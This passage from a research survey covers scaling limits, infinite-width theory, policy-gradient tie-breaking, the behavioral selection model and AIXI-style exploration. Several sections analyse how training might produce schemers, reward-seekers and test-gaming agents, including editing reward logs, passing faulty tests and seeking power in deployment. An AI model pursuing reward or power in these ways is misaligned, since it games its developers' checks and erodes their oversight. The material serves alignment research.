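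Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a similar pattern with 100 million tokens. When they kept the settings fixed across sizes, as earlier work had done, the fitted law predicted a lowest loss of 3.35 at about 10^19 arithmetic operations. Adding more computation in the recommended way then raised the loss. With retuned settings and ensembles, they reached a loss of 3.27 with the same amount of computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Extra parameters in one network speed up overfitting, whereas extra ensemble members usually reduce it. A claim about "unlimited capacity" therefore has to specify how capacity grows and what happens to regularization.

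### Good parameters that training does not find

Kim and colleagues also provide clear evidence that a network can represent a good solution that ordinary training doesn't find. They generated text from the members of an ensemble of eight 300M-parameter networks, which had a loss of 3.32. They then trained a new 300M-parameter network on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens, and it reached a loss of 3.36. Ordinary training on the original tokens alone had brought a network of the same size only to 3.57, and the estimated limit for ever larger networks was 3.43. Some setting of 300 million parameters therefore achieves a loss of 3.36, but if the extrapolation is right, ordinary training on the original tokens would not reach that loss with any number of parameters.

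In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten networks jointly as one model instead of separately. The joint model can represent everything that ten separately trained networks can, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than a single network's. Drawing on theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, they suggest that when several features of the data would each give the right answer, one training run tends to learn only one of them, while separate runs happen to learn different ones.

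These differences between recipes may disappear when the data are unlimited too. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and again extrapolated, this time to infinitely many tokens. The estimated losses for the standard recipe, the single networks with tuned weight decay and the ensembles of ever larger models all fell between 1.89 and 1.96. We should expect similar losses if all three approach the best possible predictor. The extrapolation is long, but it illustrates why an argument has to state whether data are fixed while capacity grows.

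### When the order does not matter

For the last figure in the table, Kim and colleagues first let the number of members K go to infinity for each network size N, then let N go to infinity. They prove that the opposite order gives the same result if increasing N or K alone never raises the lowest achievable loss, f(N, K).

Let m be the greatest lower bound of f over all N and K. For any margin, some pair (N₀, K₀) has a loss within that margin of m, and so does every pair in which both numbers are at least as large. The loss therefore approaches m along any path on which N and K both grow without bound. It also approaches m as the computing budget grows without bound, if the budget is divided optimally between N and K.

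The lookup table violates this condition, because adding entries raises its score and adding situations lowers it. This suggests a test for other arguments. The order of limits doesn't affect the final score if every growing quantity improves it. But if one quantity improves the score and another worsens it, as with a network's capacity and the variety of its tasks, the argument needs a specified order or relative rate of growth.

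In the experiments, the condition held only with retuned weight decay. At the customary 0.1, the loss rose between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The result also concerns only the loss, and two orders of limits that lead to the same loss could still produce systems that behave differently on text unlike the training data.

### Why infinitely wide networks may stop learning features

A network can grow wider, with more units in each layer, or deeper, with more layers. Many theorems about very large networks assume infinite width because it greatly simplifies the mathematics of training. What such a network learns depends on a choice that the phrase "infinitely wide" doesn't specify.

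Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and the output

f(x) = n^(−p) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x).

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, the weights wᵢ determine which patterns in the input x make unit i respond, and aᵢ determines how much that response contributes to the output. These patterns are the network's features. All the weights start as random numbers of ordinary size, and p is a constant that we choose.

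Because of the factor n^(−p), a gradient step with learning rate η changes each weight by about η n^(−p). The n changes add up in the output, which therefore moves by about

n × n^(−p) × η n^(−p) = η n^(1 − 2p).

η has to scale as n^(2p − 1) for the output to change at the same speed at every width. Each weight then moves by about n^(p − 1).

With p = 1/2, each weight moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million. The network still learns, because many small changes add up. But each unit still responds to almost the same random patterns as at the start, and in the limit the features don't change at all. With p = 1, the weight changes don't shrink with width, so the network learns features even in the limit.

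*Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) derives both limits and a family of limits between them. With more than two hidden layers, the counterpart of p = 1 has no useful limit under ordinary gradient descent, because the output vanishes, but it does have one under RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for p = 1/2, a fully trained, sufficiently wide network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression. Kernel regression is an older method that predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, using a measure of how similar the new input is to each training input. Here the network's design and the distribution of its starting weights fix that measure before training, so training can't improve it.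 An earlier proof by Jacot and colleagues made the layers infinitely wide one after another. The 2019 proof requires only that the narrowest layer be wide enough, so the order in which the layers widen doesn't matter.

They also computed the predictions of an infinitely wide network with 11 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It classified 77% of the images correctly, a record for a fixed similarity measure but 5 to 6 percentage points below the finite network of the same design. The finite network was trained without some standard aids to make the comparison fair. An argument that a large enough network will form an internal concept of reward assumes that large networks learn features, so theorems about the limit with p = 1/2 can't support it.

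### Width, depth and the number of steps

When width and depth both go to infinity, their order can matter even before training starts. In *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou (2023) studies how similar a network's internal responses to two inputs are. In plain multilayer networks with a suitable activation function, this similarity approaches a definite number if width goes to infinity first and depth second. If width and depth grow in a fixed ratio, the similarity stays random even in the limit, so it can differ between two infinite networks with different starting weights.

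The order of the width and depth limits doesn't matter in suitably scaled residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input. If a network has L layers and each correction is multiplied by 1/√L, the similarity approaches the same value however width and depth grow, so the two limits commute.

Hayou distinguishes this from a weaker property, which only requires the limit to be the same whether n or L goes to infinity first. For example, nL/(n² + L²) tends to 0 in either order, but it equals 1/2 whenever n = L. Checking both orders is therefore not enough for an argument about systems in which n and L grow together.

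Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extend the result to training. Their networks are linear, meaning they contain no function like φ, and each correction again carries a factor of 1/√L. For a fixed number of training steps T, they prove that the output after every step up to T approaches a definite limit, with a root-mean-square gap of at most

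C_T (1/√n + 1/√L).

The constant C_T doesn't depend on width or depth, so the limit is the same along every path.

The proof requires gradient clipping, a common technique that caps the size of each training step. Without it, the output still converges in a weaker sense, but after a single step its mean square grows without bound as depth increases, because a few random starting points produce enormous outputs. Similarly, a quantity that equals L with probability 1/L and 0 otherwise is almost always 0 when L is large, yet its mean square is L.

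The fixed number of steps matters because C_T can depend on T. If C_T doubled with every step, for instance, each extra step would require a network four times as wide and four times as deep to keep the same guarantee. Because the theorem holds T fixed while the network grows without limit, it doesn't cover training each network to convergence and then enlarging it, or training larger networks for longer, as developers usually do.

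Zhang and Hayou's experiments support the result somewhat beyond the cases the theorem covers. The outputs approached a common value as the networks grew, with widths from half the depth to twenty times the depth. This also happened with five nonlinear activation functions. But the training runs were short, with 10 or 15 steps on a small regression task and two passes over a physics dataset.

In the simplified linear model of Bordelon and colleagues, the effects of finite size build up during training, so a network can follow the infinite limit closely at first and then move away from it. Early in training, the gap between the loss of a model of size N and that of an infinitely large one shrinks like 1/N as N grows. Late in training, it shrinks like 1/N^(a − 1), where a describes how quickly the parts of the task become less important. With a = 1.5, a value they use in simulations, cutting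 the gap to a tenth takes a model ten times larger early in training and a hundred times larger late.

### How one finite quantity limits the gain from the others

The same model shows what happens when only some quantities are unlimited. The function to learn is a sum of many components, in order of decreasing importance. After T steps on D examples, a model of size N has learned roughly the first k components, where, ignoring constants,

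k ≈ min(T^(1/b), D, N), and the remaining loss is about k^(−(a − 1)).

The constant b describes how much longer the later components take to learn. (For very easy tasks the limits from data and size follow a different power.)

With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, a model of size 100 can learn about 100 components, which leaves a loss of about 0.1. It needs about 100 examples and 316 steps to learn them. Training it on a million examples for a billion steps would still leave the loss at about 0.1. Enlarging the model to 10,000 would lower the loss to 0.01, but this would take at least 10,000 examples and 100,000 steps. If model size, examples or steps stays finite, that quantity sets the minimum loss. Increasing any of the three never raises the loss in this formula, so the order of the limits doesn't affect it.

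An ensemble's error also has a lower limit, because averaging many models removes the errors that come from random starting parameters but not the errors that all models of that size share. Kim and colleagues found the same in language models, where the estimated loss for an infinite ensemble of 150M-parameter networks was worse than the 3.43 for a single infinitely large network.

The features in this model are fixed, as in the infinitely wide networks with p = 1/2. When Bordelon and colleagues trained networks on images and allowed them to learn features, the loss fell faster with computation than the model predicts. So the exact powers don't apply to such networks, but language models show similar floors.

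To measure them, one has to separate new text from repeated text. Formulas like that of Hoffmann and colleagues don't do this, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula that does, using models of 14 to 600 million parameters:

L = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/(D + ηD′)^0.435.

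D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated tokens, and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls so fast that ηD′ levels off.

For 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.7 after one pass. Repeating those tokens endlessly lowers the loss to about 2.4, the same effect as adding about four more fresh corpora of the same size. Endless fresh text would lower it to about 2.0, and going below that takes a larger network. The formula assumes that repetition never does harm. Experiments by Chai and Xiong and by Kim and colleagues contradict this in some settings, so the 2.4 figure applies to well-regularized training.

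In Bordelon and colleagues' model, the components that contribute least to the loss remain unlearned. If the same is true of large networks, the last things they learn could include how to behave in very rare situations, such as when they have an opportunity to tamper with reward.

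## Choosing among policies that are equally good in training

Many policies can be optimal in training and still differ in situations that never appear there. Suppose a system could meet 20 such situations, with two possible actions in each. It could choose its actions in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways without affecting the training reward. So even if only one way of acting in training is optimal, more than a million deterministic policies tie for the global optimum. If developers add one of these situations to training and reward one action more than the other, they halve the number of tied policies.

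If training covers every situation, a single policy might remain, but different motives could still produce it. The number of tied policies also doesn't determine how likely each one is, because the starting policy and the algorithm's implicit bias affect which of them training reaches.

### How the starting policy and the algorithm break ties

For example, a policy might choose among three actions, where A and B give a reward of 1 and C gives 0. The policy starts with probabilities of 30% for A, 10% for B and 60% for C, and each action has its own parameter θ. Any policy that never picks C is a global optimum, however it divides its choices between A and B.

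Under the exact softmax policy gradient, the parameter of A rises at the rate π(A)(1 − J), and that of B at the rate π(B)(1 − J), where J is the expected reward. A's parameter rises three times as fast at first, simply because the policy picks A three times as often. This widens the gap between them, so the ratio keeps growing. It follows from the two rates that

e^(−θ(B)) − e^(−θ(A))

never changes. If each e^θ starts out equal to the action's probability, this difference is 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. So e^θ(B) can never exceed 1/6.67 = 0.15, while e^θ(A) grows without bound. When the expected reward reaches 0.99, the policy picks A 95% of the time and B only 4% of the time, and B's share then tends to zero.

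The exact natural policy gradient adds the same amount to the parameters for A and B at every step, since both actions give the same reward. The probability of A therefore stays three times that of B, and the policy ends up picking A 75% of the time and B 25%. The two algorithms start from the same point but reach different global optima.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates such rich-get-richer dynamics. The strategies a model happens to try early can determine which solution it learns. Similarly, when several ways of reasoning lead to equally good answers, the ones it tries early can determine which it learns.

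*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training can't select a motive that exploration never reaches, just as it can't reinforce an action that the policy never takes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small table of action probabilities trained with GRPO. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, but a trait that no action displayed could not change.

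Training runs that start from the same model can also produce very different models by chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The runs ended with noticeably different personalities, including one that claimed human-like feelings and one that praised its own answers to get a high score. This is an extreme case because the runs didn't share a fixed reward, which would have given them a common optimum and limited how much they could differ.

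### The behavioral selection model

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which predicts a system's motives from how strongly training selects for the behaviour each motive produces and from everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. They call these other influences implicit priors.

The model treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. One pattern might make a robot reach for any trash it sees. Training selects a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence on the system's actions. A motive is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a certain outcome. Calling a pattern a motive only describes behaviour, so the network doesn't need to contain a distinct part that represents the motive.

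To work out which motives training selects for, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates answers. In simplified form, the graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power.

One approach is to identify a motive by the outcome it aims for, then check whether pursuing that outcome would increase the motive's influence in deployment. The result can depend on what the system can do. For example, a system might want a high reward number in its log files. If the only way to get one is to pass the tests, training selects for this motive. But if the system can edit the log files without affecting the reward that training uses, editing them does not increase the motive's influence.

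Three kinds of motive are maximally selected under this graph. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes them as follows:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker.
- Schemers want something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power.
- Mixtures of narrow drives contain many motives further from reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together produce the most strongly selected behaviour.

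All three behave the same way in training. Suppose one of the coding tests is wrong, and the agent can pass it only by writing code that the developers wouldn't want. The fitness-seeker passes the test for the reward, and the schemer passes it to avoid losing influence. The mixture passes it because one of its drives is to pass tests, faulty or not. A system that only wanted to write the code its developers intended would fail the test and get less reward, so a flawed reward selects against the intended motive.

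In deployment, the three could act very differently. A schemer would probably try to gain power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A fitness-seeker might keep doing whatever training would reward, perhaps because it can't rule out that it is still in training. The mixture's behavior would depend on its drives, and might be much the same as in training.

Ties also occur within the first kind. A system could care about the reward for the whole attempt or only about the return of its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Redwood Research notes that the two coincide when there is a single reward at the end, as is common for language models. But a system that cared only about its current action might find it harder to take over, since one action is rarely enough.

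Another fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, wants to shape behaviour in deployment even if that means getting less reward. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", truthfully offering a high reward for harmful behaviour in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it, while an influence-seeker would refuse because developers might not deploy a system that accepted. However, if developers keep discarding systems that fail such tests, they add a selection pressure that the simple graph omits. Strict reward-seekers are then no longer maximally selected, and influence-seekers and schemers may survive.

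Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect powerful systems to be maximally selected, because developers won't optimize their behaviour arbitrarily hard. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried to. They compare their approach to Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts a prior without replacing it. Similarly, selection makes some motives more probable, but the motive whose probability rises most may not be the most probable one.

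Mallen conceded in a 2026 clarification that the model omits what a system concludes when it reflects on its own motives, and that such reflection may be the main cause of those motives. Mallen also expects motives to change during deployment as systems share memories and learn from one another, much as culture has shaped human motives in ways that natural selection doesn't explain. If so, even a correct account of the tied policies at the end of training wouldn't predict a system's later motives.

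### What could decide between the three kinds

Simplicity favors fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of drives, because one general goal may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. A general goal is also useful in more situations, so training reinforces it more often. Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, which further favors schemers, but only if networks are about equally likely to learn each goal.

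Speed, by contrast, favors narrow drives. A narrow drive can produce the right action at once, while a fitness-seeker has to work out what brings reward, and a schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal. Some of the pressure toward speed is ordinary selection by reward, for example when developers reduce the reward for long answers. But a network's depth also limits how many steps of computation it can do in a row before each output, whatever the reward. Fitness-seekers and schemers could partly avoid the extra reasoning by relying on habits and only occasionally checking whether those habits still serve their goal.

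Pretraining matters because it determines which ways of thinking a model starts with. A model that learned from human text, including descriptions of how its developers want it to behave, may adopt the intended motive especially easily. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this influence to fade as reinforcement learning optimizes behaviour harder.

The example with actions A, B and C suggests a limit to this. Endless training eliminated C even though C started with the highest probability, so the starting policy had no lasting effect on reward. But the starting probabilities of A and B determined which of them ended up more probable, and the softmax policy gradient increased the difference. More selection may therefore remove the habits from pretraining that reduce reward while preserving, or even strengthening, those that don't.

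The paper gives one example of an influence that more selection doesn't remove. A schemer needs some computation that makes it seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If the result in training is always to seek reward, this computation never changes what the system does, and it may gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Weight decay could contribute by shrinking the parameters involved. The argument is weaker if a schemer sometimes has to choose between reward and its goal during training, because then the computation affects its behaviour.

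Finally, the outcome may depend on the path of training. A system that is caught and penalized a few times for an obvious way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Each update depends on the patterns that earlier updates left, and a graph of a single typical episode can't represent this. Mallen and Shlegeris consider path dependence somewhat plausible, and acknowledge that their model would not be very helpful if path dependence is strong.

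A mixture of drives may also stop being maximally selected as training becomes more varied. In a new environment, the mixture may lack a suitable drive, while a system that thinks about reward can work out what to do. Training would then strengthen the general motive to seek reward. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each might be enough.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

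*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about a mathematical toy model, examines when reward-seeking wins this competition. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so schemers that reason this way also count.

The model divides all attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share that do. Let s be the expected reward of these attempts, the reward-seeking skill, and h the expected reward of the others, the local skill. The overall expected reward is

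J = p·s + (1 − p)·h.

The quantities p, s and h all lie between 0 and 1, and training can raise or lower each through its log-odds (for p, this is the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). If training follows the gradient of J, the log-odds change at these rates:

- for p, p(1 − p)(s − h);
- for s, αp · s(1 − s);
- for h, β(1 − p) · h(1 − h).

The constants α and β, called learnabilities, set how fast the two skills improve relative to how fast p changes. The first rate makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more than local habits. The other two make each skill improve faster the more often the model uses it. Both skills can reach 1, so the model can in principle earn full reward with or without thinking about reward.

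Suppose that p starts at 1%, s at 0.5 and h at 0.1, with α = β = 1, so reward-seeking is rare but five times as successful. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about s − h, and it would have to fall from 100 to 2 for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts. But the local skill gets 99% of the practice and catches up after about 13 units of time. By then 1/p has fallen only to about 96, which means the share of reward-seeking has risen from 1% to about 1.04%. From then on local habits earn more, and p falls towards zero as training continues.

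If both skills instead learn 50 times more slowly (α = β = 0.02), the gap between them lasts much longer, and reward-seeking passes 50% while the local skill is still only about 0.17. The reward-seeking skill then gets most of the practice, and p approaches 1. The expected reward approaches 1 in both cases, so we can't tell from the final reward which kind of system training has produced.

*Physics of RL* identifies two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment. It can start with a higher skill than local habits, provided those habits don't improve too fast, as in the second case, or it can start level and learn much faster. In the equations, when the two skills are equal, the reward-seeking skill pulls ahead only if αp is greater than β(1 − p). At p = 1%, it has to learn more than 99 times as fast as the local skill.

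### How the number of environments changes the winner

What the model learns in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose n environments have the same starting values, and changes in how often the model reasons about reward carry over fully between them, but neither skill carries over at all. The log-odds of p then change n times as fast. Fifty environments with α = β = 1 therefore give the same outcome as one environment with α = β = 0.02, and reward-seeking wins.

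The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to emerge. With the same starting skills, it takes roughly 30 environments if p starts at 1%, 300 at 0.1%, and 3,000 at 0.01%. These points lie almost on a straight line on a log-log plot, the pattern that *Physics of RL* calls a scaling law for the emergence of reward-seeking.

The result depends on what carries over between environments. If local skills carried over fully and the tendency to reason about reward didn't, more environments would help the local habits. Reward-seeking can also lose in intermediate cases. Suppose the tendency carries over fully and both skills carry over at a tenth of full strength. With n environments, the tendency changes n times as fast and the skills improve 1 + 0.1(n − 1) times as fast, so the tendency's relative advantage stays below 10. If the tendency starts at 1%, it needs an advantage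 of roughly 30 to win, so it loses no matter how many environments there are.

The post also reports simulations in which the environments differ. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and learning carries over more strongly between nearby points. Starting values and learning speeds vary at random, and there are up to 10,000 environments. Reward-seeking again becomes more common with more environments, provided that it improves skill on average and carries over at least as well as local skills. The simulations rescale the distances to keep the number of environments manageable, so only the slopes of the resulting lines are meaningful.

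According to the post, reward-seeking need not develop even in infinitely long training, because in the extreme case a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment. The toy model supports this, since in the first example with one environment, more training steps only make reward-seeking rarer. Adding environments can reverse the outcome, but that is a different limit from adding steps.

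### Objections to the toy model and evidence so far

One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for learning skills. If reward-seeking were a single general skill that could replace hundreds of local ones, it might reduce the penalty so much that it would win however rare it was at the start. But if it worked only by drawing on local skills, it would add to the penalty without a benefit, and training should favor the local skills alone. The post mentions a related variant in which improving local skills also improves reward-seeking but not vice versa, which makes it easier for reward-seeking to win.

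The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments, so generality can't distinguish reward-seeking from local skill. This limits what the model can predict, because its equations would be the same if p were the share of attempts that use careful planning or check their own work. According to the post, they could also apply to power-seeking. More varied training may favor general patterns without favoring reward-seeking over other general patterns that would also work. Another commenter added that narrow drives might be easier to learn than reward-seeking, because they direct the AI's attention to strategies that work in a particular setting.

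A third objection is that the model combines two distinctions, whether a system plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. For example, a health app rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and step count could plan ahead to force the user to exercise without tampering with how its reward is calculated. The author replied that the model is meant to separate taking actions that bring reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it. The model doesn't address whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad.

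The post also lists several unrealistic assumptions in the model: every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, reward-seeking is a single quantity, progress on one skill never helps the other, and effects from different environments add up. It suggests testing the model on small language models, where researchers could set the starting share of reward-seeking, measure how well each skill carries over, and check whether varied training has the predicted effect. Until someone does this, the thresholds describe only the equations and can't be treated as estimates for real systems.

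There is better evidence for the general idea that starting frequency and reward together determine how a behaviour spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions of how reinforcement learning changes a language model's behaviours, and compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Under GRPO, each batch changes the log-weight of a behaviour by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

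where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the group, and κη is a constant of the training method. If these attempts score g higher than the rest, measured in standard deviations, then Ā = (1 − π)g, and the change is proportional to π(1 − π)g. This has the same form as the rate for p in the toy model. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its later frequency, but some frequencies changed dramatically. Taking the reward advantage into account as well made the predictions more accurate.

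These predictions are about behaviours that an observer can count, which is harder to do with motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes attempts to find out whether a model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Almost any question about reward led the model to reason at length about what the test was really for and what its designers wanted it to think. The resulting text was compatible with nearly any interpretation.

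In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and reported tests on several training setups. Apollo Research and OpenAI had also developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what another authority, such as users or the law, favors. Applying the test at different stages of reinforcement learning shows whether the model increasingly sides with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce this shift toward the grader in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication can't establish which tie-breaker was responsible, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable answers always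 makes a model more of a reward-seeker.

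## Bayes-optimal policies and agents that explore everything

Unlike the outcome of training, a Bayes-optimal policy doesn't depend on the starting parameters or the algorithm. It depends on a prior instead. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν, and let V_ν(π) be the expected discounted reward that policy π collects there. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes

Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π),

where the sum runs over all the environments that the prior covers.

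The policy can respond to everything the agent has seen. After each observation, the agent reweights the environments by how probable each one made that observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including any later reward it could gain from what it learns. The formula contains no separate bonus for exploring, so the agent explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

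### When an untried action is worth trying

Suppose a known action pays 1 at every step forever. An untried action pays 10 at every step with probability p and 0 at every step otherwise, and an agent that tries it can't go back. With a discount factor of γ, a payment of 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Trying the new action is therefore worthwhile only if

10p/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ), which means p > 10%.

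The discount factor cancels out, so a more patient agent has the same threshold.

Now suppose the agent can return to the known action after one bad step. Trying the new action is then worthwhile if

10p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ), which means p > (1 − γ)/(10 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01/9.01, or about 0.11%. With γ = 0.999, it is about 0.011%.

If p is 1%, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 tries the action when it can return and never tries it when it can't. If the action would in fact have yielded 10 in the second case, the agent misses nine tenths of the available reward forever and is still Bayes-optimal. It also never finds out, because it could learn this only by trying the action.

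### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every computable environment. A common choice of prior is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer is thus 1,024 times less likely. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, but others can do better in particular environments.

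The length of a program depends on the programming language, but this matters little for pure prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recalls that a predictor with such a prior makes only a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and that changing the language changes this limit by at most a constant. The paper proves that AIXI has no such guarantee, because AIXI has to choose which parts of the environment to learn about.

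Leike and Hutter's proof constructs a prior they call dogmatic. It starts with any computable policy π and a mixture ξ of all computable environments under an ordinary prior. It then defines another environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates, which they call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small ε, so every computable environment still has some probability.

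With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, departing from π is therefore worth at most 0.0099. The agent sticks to π as long as doing so has a value above 0.01 under ξ. Nothing it observes while following π can weaken its belief about hell, because both environments produce the same observations until it departs.

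For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, since future punishment can't deter it.

Leike and Hutter also show that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some prior of this kind makes that policy the only optimal one. So a claim that an advanced system will "behave like AIXI" predicts nothing definite about its actions until someone specifies the prior. Requiring the language behind the prior to be similar to an ordinary one does little to exclude dogmatic priors, because with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter consider such languages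 unnatural, but don't know of a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### Asymptotic optimality

An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whichever environment of a class it is in. Let V*_ν(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could still get in environment ν after history h, and let V^π_ν(h) be what the agent's policy gets, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The strong version of the definition requires that, for every ν in the class,

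V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to 0.

This definition includes no prior and ignores what the agent loses while learning. It also compares the agent only with policies that start from where the agent is now. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every policy earns 0 therefore counts as optimal.

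An asymptotically optimal agent tries the untried action in both versions of the example, however small p is. If the action gives a reward of 10, never trying it would leave the agent permanently short of the optimal reward, so the agent must try it at some point with probability 1. It can't tell beforehand whether the reward is 10 or 0, so it must also try the action when the reward is 0. In the version where the agent can't return, it then gets 0 forever, which still counts as optimal under the definition.

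Bayes-optimal agents generally don't meet this standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that AIXI doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, even with a prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a simpler, ordinary prior. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 before an unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this change never comes, and spreads the other 50% over all possible values of i, with later ones less likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

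At the start, trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the change never comes is now 102/103, or about 99%. Trying again is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops trying, and if the change comes at step 1,000, it never finds out.

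Leike and Hutter note an important exception. A Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in Markov decision processes where it can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. The untried action shows why both conditions matter. If the agent can return, the threshold (1 − γ)/(10 − γ) falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, so any positive p is eventually enough to justify trying the action. The threshold stays at 10% if the agent can't return.

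Asymptotically optimal agents need some further reason to explore, and Thompson sampling can provide one. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. This achieves weak asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) achieve the strong version with an agent called Inq, provided that Inq doesn't become more and more farsighted. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its exploration has to be random, because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

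An agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, but it can still miss something that appears only at ever longer intervals. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions, take random actions at a constant rate. This guarantees only that the agent comes within some margin of optimal performance, where the margin depends on the exploration rate. The paper also notes that an earlier attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions.

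### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

In the class of all computable environments, trying each action once is not enough. Suppose an agent carries out some plan n − 1 times and never again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan for the nth time, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent can't rule out that it is in this environment, where it would pass up the highest reward each time it declined to try the plan again.

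Cohen and colleagues turn this into their Try Everything Lemma. The lemma applies to any computable plan, any number of steps, and any type of situation that a program could recognize and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows the plan for that many steps from that type of situation infinitely often.

The proof uses a No Heaven assumption, meaning that the agent's expected future reward in the real environment does not approach the maximum. An agent already getting nearly the highest reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the hypothetical environment, so it could stop exploring. The assumption still allows the agent to get the highest reward at infinitely many steps. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

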